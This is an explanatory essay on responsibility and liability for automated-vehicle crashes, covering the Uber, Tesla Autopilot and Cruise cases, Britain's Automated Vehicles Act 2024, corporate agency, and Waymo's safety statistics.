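At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, called "action suppression", during which the car did not brake hard or warn the operator. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber added it because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and might have braked or swerved violently for no reason.

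The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the collision could no longer be prevented. Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

Removing the pause alone would not have given the car time to reach the system's maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. Uber later removed the pause, quadrupled the limit and let the system brake to make a crash less severe.

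The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's engineers had set to switch off whenever their system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way of ranking commands from both. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results may be optimistic, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the system on a track with a dummy and also found that it would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, which it could presumably have done before the crash.

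### What Vasquez was doing

Uber banned phones and required its operators to watch the road with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

Records the police obtained from streaming companies show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes when it hit Herzberg, so the show began before the car left Uber's premises. A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, for about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

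Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that operators used to report problems, but the tablet's data showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It concluded that Vasquez would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road.

It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a relaxation of attention closely related to automation bias. This explains part of what she did, since almost anyone could come to expect another uneventful trip after 73 of them. But complacency excuses her less than it would someone whose attention drifted during a dull shift, because she had a show playing before the drive started.

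### What Uber had left undone

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. That autumn it introduced the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice if they were using a phone.

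Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job.

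The 18 operators matter for the knowledge condition. Uber could not have known that Vasquez would watch television that night, but it knew that its operators used their phones and that its software relied on those operators in an emergency. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber was therefore like the driver with epilepsy, who knows that a seizure may come but not when.

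The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgement. The findings do not rank the parties by guilt, because the agency investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

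### One defendant

Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She handled the case because prosecutors in neighbouring Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company's failings. She did not decide whether to charge Vasquez, and the case went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020.

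Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in Herzberg's death, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15. She did not stand trial on that charge. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

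Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The offense concerns the risk a person takes, so the conviction fits Himmelreich's view that people can be responsible for a risk even when they do not control the particular outcome. Uber had also risked other people's lives, with a whole fleet of cars.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

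The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators and pilots struggling with confusing automated systems.

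Vasquez is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone, and not one at all if the term covers only blameless people. She was looking at her phone, while the Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft. She could see the road, had working brakes and knew the rule.

But the term also covers a guilty person who receives more than her share of the blame. To prevent the death, Vasquez could have watched the road. Uber could have kept the second operator, checked the recordings, preserved the tracking history or kept Volvo's braking system on. Several of these measures would probably have been enough on their own. Uber also had months to act, while Vasquez had a few seconds once Herzberg was in view, and Uber's decisions affected how likely Vasquez was to be watching. Judged by what each could have done, Uber had more control over whether someone like Herzberg would die, but only Vasquez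 faced a criminal charge.

Uber's defenders can reasonably reply that blame depends on both how much control people had and how badly they used it. Vasquez broke a simple rule to entertain herself. The engineers who suppressed braking were trying to prevent false alarms, and those who switched off Volvo's system had a technical reason. This again looks like the problem of many hands.

The reply is more convincing for the engineers than for the managers. An identifiable person decided to remove the second operator, and someone was responsible for checking the recordings after the company had found 18 people using their phones. A prosecutor might have concluded that none of them was criminally negligent, but no court examined their excuses.

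So Vasquez deserved blame, and probation does not seem excessive for what she did. The disproportion was that nobody else at Uber faced a criminal charge. Uber did face other consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its operation in Tempe.

Like the Patriot batteries, Uber's test satisfied the deployment constraint, because Vasquez was in the driver's seat and could justly be blamed if she failed to watch. A company can meet the constraint cheaply by hiring someone for that role.

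### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

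McGee had already settled with the victims' side when their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami in 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not suited to, monitored their attention by checking for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera, and had not designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

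In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a podcast that the car's vision system had detected the parked vehicle but had neither warned McGee nor braked. Both accounts could be true. McGee's foot on the accelerator may explain why the car did not slow down, but not why it gave no warning.

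Causation was probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee would have had to steer, and might have hesitated to reach for the phone. But drivers of ordinary cars also reach for their phones, and nobody can be sure what he would have done.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes a problem that Uber's engineers had also faced. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. To reduce false alarms, both companies accepted that the machine would miss some hazards and relied on a human to catch them, which is defensible only if the human is likely to be watching.

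The jury learned much of what the car had detected from data that the plaintiffs had struggled to get. Cummings said that someone had deleted the data and that a forensic specialist had recovered it. She accused Tesla of a cover-up. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla said in its motion that the judge had rejected the claim of bad faith.

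### From 33 per cent to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 per cent. The jury valued the total harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo's injuries and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla had to pay only its share of this compensation. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and the court did not reduce these by McGee's share.

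| | Full amount | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67 per cent share came to $86.43 million, but he was no longer a defendant, so the verdict did not order him to pay it.

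The percentages express the jurors' judgement of how badly each party behaved. If the plaintiffs were right, the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, and there is no way to measure how much of the death each one caused. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 15 per cent or 50. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation, but the punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of the total, did not depend on the percentages.

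Money can be divided this way more easily than the duty to explain. Kiener holds that everyone who contributed to an accident is answerable for all of it. Angulo could reasonably expect Tesla to explain fully what its car did, even though Tesla owed him only a third of his compensation.

### Why the two cases came out so differently

A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty and cannot divide guilt by percentage. Uber's failings might have persuaded a judge to give Vasquez a lighter sentence, but the court could not assign any of the blame to Uber by convicting her. Prosecutors would have had to charge the company or its managers separately and prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The Florida jury could assign part of the fault to Tesla without having to decide that McGee was innocent.

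The contrast is partly due to the two humans' relationships with the companies. Vasquez was Uber's employee, and an employer normally has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work. Herzberg's family could have sought compensation from Uber even if Vasquez alone had been at fault. McGee was Tesla's customer, so the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla itself had done something wrong. A civil court therefore had more reason to examine the company's conduct in Florida than in Arizona, where the early settlement meant that no jury examined it.

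Punitive damages also blur the line between civil and criminal law. According to the Florida precedent that Tesla cites, a manufacturer must have shown "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". That standard is close to blameworthiness and goes well beyond a duty to pay. The operator received the only criminal punishment in Arizona, while the only punishment in the Florida lawsuit went to the company, even though the jury thought the driver twice as much at fault. The jurors thought the company deserved punishment, so for them there was no retribution gap of the kind Danaher predicted.

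Cummings, a paid witness for the plaintiffs, said on the podcast that Tesla had dodged responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat". Her remark describes Tesla's defence better than it describes McGee, who, like Vasquez, was clearly at fault. After the verdict, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs were blaming the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. The jury could accept McGee's admission and still blame Tesla, because one person's admission does not show that nobody else was responsible.

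### The appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Claims Journal reported that she upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

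Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This does not follow, since a company with a third of the fault may still have behaved recklessly. Tesla has a stronger argument in *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla says the evidence on punitive damages was practically the same in both cases.

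There is also a dispute about arithmetic. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The $200 million award is about 1.6 times the full $129 million, but 4.7 times the $42.57 million that Tesla has to pay. Tesla says that the limit applies to the smaller figure, and that the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the limit of three times, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. If the court leaves the compensation as it is, the main possibilities are:

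| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the award | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit it to three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit it to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Remove it | None | $42.57 million |

Only the last of these would leave Tesla better off than the $60 million settlement, unless the court also cuts the compensation or overturns the finding of fault.

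Florida's legislature could change the rules for later crashes. A bill by Senator Tom Leek would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in specified circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but he can introduce it again.

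## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and responsibility for cars without a driver

Arizona prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez because she was sitting in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a taxi with nobody inside it ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

### What the Cruise car did

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman stepped onto a crosswalk against the pedestrian signal and first crossed the Cruise car's lane. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and its driver fled.

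The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the car braked about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her and the car stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second later the car set off again to pull over. This manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes another crash less likely. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until it detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have continued for 100 feet.

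Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them.

The technical report found no hardware or software failure, so the car apparently worked as built. But someone at Cruise still acted carelessly in deciding to let a car move off by itself after hitting an object that might be a person. Koopman guesses that complaints about Cruise cars blocking traffic encouraged such decisions.

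### What Cruise told the regulators

By the time Cruise met its regulators the next day, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging, including the chief executive. Cruise showed city officials the whole video and discussed the dragging with them. Others learned less:

- The California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose the second movement.
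- A Cruise representative telephoned the state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides. According to a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), he said that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, received the full video, but the part with the dragging had failed to play in the meeting. Cruise's written report that day left the dragging out, and so did its update eight days later.

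A paralegal drafted the federal report with little oversight. But Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had both approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and announced that, according to the firm, the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the oral briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Later in 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, so it does not strictly contradict the law firm's finding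 about the briefings.

### Who paid, and for what

| Consequence for Cruise | For the injury | For the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8 million to $12 million, reportedly | |
| Suspension of driverless permits | One ground | Another ground |
| Federal civil penalty | | $1,500,000 |
| Federal criminal fine | | $500,000 |
| State utilities commission fine | | $112,500 |

The settlement figure comes from Fortune (2024). The state fine was $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission lacked a full account, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.

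All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for omissions in Cruise's accounts of what happened. The suspension was the only official sanction for how the car drove. The DMV found that the cars might be unable to respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and separately that Cruise's omissions had put the public at risk. It let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

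None of the fines were imposed on an individual. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also released Cruise's current and former directors, officers and employees from civil penalties over the reports, once the company had paid and the order had expired. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive. The federal prosecutors counted in Cruise's favour that the people it had identified as responsible for the conduct no longer worked there. Those people lost their jobs over the report, but nobody seems to have been held personally responsible for the decision that let the car move.

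### Authorising a car and naming a company

Britain's Parliament tried to settle such questions beforehand. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car only if it passes a self-driving test. To pass, the car must be able to travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally" in specified places and conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather.

"Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot, which both relied on a person to watch the road. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass the test by putting someone like Vasquez in the driver's seat to watch the road. The Act also makes it a crime for a business to promote an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself.

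Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The transport secretary must draw up a statement of safety principles, aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and at improving road safety overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the transport secretary can authorise any car.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, which Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes as responsible for the way the vehicle drives. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the car up to the standard of the test, and a public register records its name. The arrangement resembles the blank check because the entity takes on responsibility before anyone switches the car on, but the entity will usually be a company.

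If an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the entity to prevent a repetition, make amends to other road users, or pay a penalty. To decide whether the car broke a rule, officials ask whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, assuming that nothing could be proved about the driver's state of mind. They don't have to show that anyone in the company was careless.

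### The person in the driving seat

Some authorised cars will carry a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but is not driving. While the car drives itself, she commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it runs a red light while she is reading. She remains responsible for a driver's other duties, such as staying sober.

The car may demand that the user-in-charge take over. It must then give her enough time to prepare, keep driving safely during that time, and warn her again when it ends. If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the time is up. But the car must also be able to deal safely with a failure to respond, and if it does not, she is protected from conviction for the resulting offence. Even after she takes over, she is not guilty of an offence that results from something the car did earlier, if she drives as well as a careful and competent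 driver could in that situation.

These rules follow the control condition quite closely. They protect a person from blame while she has no control, and the warning period gives her a fair chance to regain it. One weakness is that a defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that she was a user-in-charge at the time. She may need data from the company, which may be the other suspect.

When a car travels with no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, which was the task of Cruise's remote staff. Using a car without either a driver or a licensed operator is a crime, and if the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

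### False or missing safety information

The Act's most severe rules for companies concern information. A self-driving entity or operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety-relevant information it has a duty to provide. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

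The government may require the company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for its information. If the information is false, the nominated person also commits the offence unless they prove that they were diligent. A senior manager who consented to the company's offence or connived in it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind later kills or seriously injures someone. A manager who connives in the basic offence also commits it, so the longer sentence appears to apply to managers too.

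The nominated individual is the Act's closest equivalent to a human blank check. This person agrees in advance to answer for the truth of what the company tells the government, but not for what its cars do. Nominees who checked the information properly have a defence, so the role avoids Kiener's objection that consent cannot replace fault. It could still create a moral crumple zone within the company, because the Act does not require the nominee to be senior, and a junior employee with little access to the engineers might accept the role to keep a job.

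### The same crash in Leeds

Suppose the San Francisco accident happened in Leeds after all these rules had come into force, with an authorised taxi and a licensed operator.

The taxi's insurer pays the woman first. An earlier statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, makes the insurer liable if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The car need only have partly caused the accident, so the Nissan's role does not release the insurer. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. A court might reduce the amount because she crossed against the signal.

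The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. That could be the Nissan's driver, if the police find him, or the manufacturer. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon had to litigate for years over Autopilot's design. In Leeds the insurer would have to bring that kind of case, and the woman could be paying for treatment with the insurer's money in the meantime.

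Several investigations may follow. Government inspectors try to find the cause without deciding who is to blame, as the NTSB does in the United States, and can demand data and search premises. Separately, transport officials consider whether to suspend the car's authorisation or impose a penalty. The police look for the Nissan's driver, and a court could convict him for his driving and for failing to stop.

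It is much less clear whether a court could convict anyone for the dragging. The car had no user-in-charge, and the Act does not make it a crime to build a car that drives badly. The company would probably face a civil penalty, since a human who moved off without checking would be driving carelessly. If the woman had died, prosecutors could also consider corporate manslaughter under older law, but they would need to prove a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part.

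The incomplete report is easier to prosecute. The company could be guilty, along with its nominated individual and perhaps any senior manager who approved the text. The 14-year offence would not apply, because the company withheld the information after the dragging had happened. It would apply if engineers had seen a car drag a dummy in an earlier test and the company had hidden the result.

British law would therefore treat the injury separately from the reporting of it, much as the American authorities did, though individuals would face a greater legal threat. This separation makes sense because engineers can work carefully and still miss a rare kind of accident, whereas anyone who knows about the dragging can report it. The control and knowledge conditions for responsibility are therefore easy to satisfy when a report is false.

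### Late 2026, and two other systems

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it takes effect only on dates that ministers set. The official online text still marks some provisions as prospective. In September 2026, Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reported that detailed regulations were still to come and that the government aimed for full implementation in 2027. So the Leeds example describes how the statutes fit together, and no British court has yet applied the whole scheme to a crash.

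Germany and California assign responsibility differently. A 2021 German law requires each autonomous car to have a human technical supervisor, who need not watch the car constantly but must be able to switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The car's keeper must insure it and is liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper is not at fault. The law thus connects an identifiable person to each journey, but that person may be blamed for problems nobody could solve from a control room. In California, since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record of how the cars behave, which the DMV can use when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

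### Whether a liable party is enough

If "responsible" means liable, the British scheme satisfies step 1 of the argument against autonomous machines, the requirement that someone be responsible for every life-and-death decision. The liable party in Leeds is an insurer that did nothing wrong and made no decisions about the car's design. It pays because Parliament wanted victims to receive money quickly.

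Liability without fault is fairer for a taxi company than for Kiener's military commander, because the company earns money from every ride and can include the penalties in its costs. But if it can easily afford the penalties, they may not change how it behaves.

The Act does less for answerability. The entity must answer to the government, which can summon its staff to interviews and demand documents, but it has no general duty under the Act to explain itself to the injured woman. Officials who pass on information obtained from the company commit an offence unless regulations or another law allow it. The inspectors' report may tell her what happened, but ministers will decide in regulations whether and how to publish such reports, so she could receive full compensation without learning why the car started moving again.

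Where the principle of human responsibility concerns blame, the Act mostly replaces it with requirements that a company pay, correct the fault and tell the truth. It leaves aside who deserved blame for a car's decision. This is sensible if the alternative is to search for a guilty engineer after every collision, but it would disappoint anyone who agrees with Sparrow that the victim is owed a person who can be held responsible for the decision itself.

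### Whether a company can be responsible

The Act also relies heavily on companies, which are not humans. A defender of the principle could reply that a company's responsibility is only shorthand for that of its members, which is roughly Miller's view of groups.

The philosopher Christian List disagrees, arguing in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in earlier work with Philip Pettit, that some organisations are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge them, and has enough control over which it chooses, and a well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures.

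One argument for treating the company as a separate agent is that its judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose a taxi company will launch its service if the software is safe enough and the remote staff are ready. Three directors vote on each condition:

| | Is the software safe enough? | Are the staff ready? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
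| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the directors accepts each condition, so the company's rule requires it to launch, even though two of the three directors think it should not. If the launch kills someone, it would be misleading to say that the company did what most of its directors thought it should.

This does not excuse the directors, who adopted the voting rule. The two who foresaw a danger could also have objected when they saw the result. List and Pettit accept that individuals can also be responsible for their own parts. Their argument is most useful where those parts are small and excusable but the organisation could have done better, as with the Herald of Free Enterprise. It is less necessary for Cruise's reports, because two identifiable executives approved a narrative that left out the most important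 fact.

If List is right, step 2 is false, because something other than a human can be responsible. List accepts this and thinks that artificial systems might one day qualify too. Meanwhile, he suggests, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. The British Act is such an arrangement. But anyone who defends it by saying that the company is truly responsible cannot exclude machines merely because they are not human, and has to explain why a company can be responsible if a car cannot.

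Fining a company works only because people feel the effects. Shareholders lose money, managers fear for their jobs, and staff may be embarrassed. Champagne and Tonkens made a similar point when they compared fining a company with punishing a robot. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering, the only way to punish a company is to hurt its members.

They may also be the wrong members. After the crash Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce, and most of those people must have had no part in the reports. General Motors' shareholders ultimately pay for a fine on its subsidiary, including some who did not know what a minimal risk condition was.

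List's side can reply that an agent may respond to criticism through its parts without those parts being responsible. A person changes her behaviour only because her brain cells react, and nobody blames the cells. NHTSA's order required Cruise to write a plan for better reporting and meet the regulator every 90 days, which could improve the company's conduct without making anyone suffer. But the comparison fails in one respect, because cells have no interests, while an employee who loses her job for a report someone else made has a complaint of her own. It may be reasonable to require the company itself to pay, explain and improve, but punishment still needs a link to the people who did wrong.

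A company can also cease to exist. In December 2024, a month after the criminal settlement, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. If the entity responsible for a car disappears, the British Act lets the government withdraw the car's authorisation, and the insurer would still owe compensation for earlier accidents. But the engineers who could explain a particular decision may by then be working elsewhere.

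## Waymo's crash record and the cost in lives of restricting a machine

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, kept expanding after General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its competitor Cruise. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and they seem to have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. A city that applies the deployment constraint and bans the cars because nobody would deserve blame for their mistakes must therefore expect more injuries, though it will more often be able to blame a driver for them.

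### Injuries over 100 million miles

Waymo publishes the figures itself. It takes the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, the federal regulator, divides them by the miles its cars have driven without a driver, and compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Converted to 100 million miles, the figures are:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
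| Someone killed or seriously injured | 21 | 1 |
| Anyone injured | 377 | 67 |
| Pedestrian injured | 34 | 3 |
| Cyclist injured | 24 | 3 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 16 | 3 |

The first two rows follow from the published rates, which for serious crashes are 0.21 per million miles with human drivers and 0.01 with Waymo. The other rows come from Waymo's counts, such as 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 the benchmark predicts. The rows overlap, and they count crashes rather than people, so the number of people hurt is probably higher. Both columns include crashes that were someone else's fault.

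If Waymo's cars replaced 100 million miles of average human driving, one would expect about 20 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate for human drivers. Because three is a small number, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100 million miles by the usual statistical test, which is still only a seventh of the human rate.

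### How Waymo built the benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records of crashes and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injuries of any kind, since drivers do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human figure would fall from 377 to about 256, still nearly four times Waymo's. They do not make this correction to the figure for serious injuries.

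The choice of human drivers for the comparison is more debatable. The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. A passenger who cannot get a Waymo may ride with a sober professional in a new car, but nobody publishes good data on how often taxi drivers crash per mile. Waymo cites a Swiss Re study of insurance claims, done with Waymo, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

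Another weakness is that the count of three serious crashes could rise. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report before publication.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a company's name on its side. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with those that human drivers had reported.

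By this standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure covers different years and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which probably made its cars look worse because they drive mostly in the crowded parts.

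This study is not entirely independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, and Waymo's competitors do not publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

Averages can also hide conditions in which a machine does badly. Gizmodo describes a study that matched automated cars with human drivers in similar situations. The automated cars generally had fewer accidents, but their accident rate was 5.25 times higher at dawn and dusk and about twice as high when turning.

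### Whether the cars save lives

In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open and that there were many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90 per cent less often on a wide range of measures.

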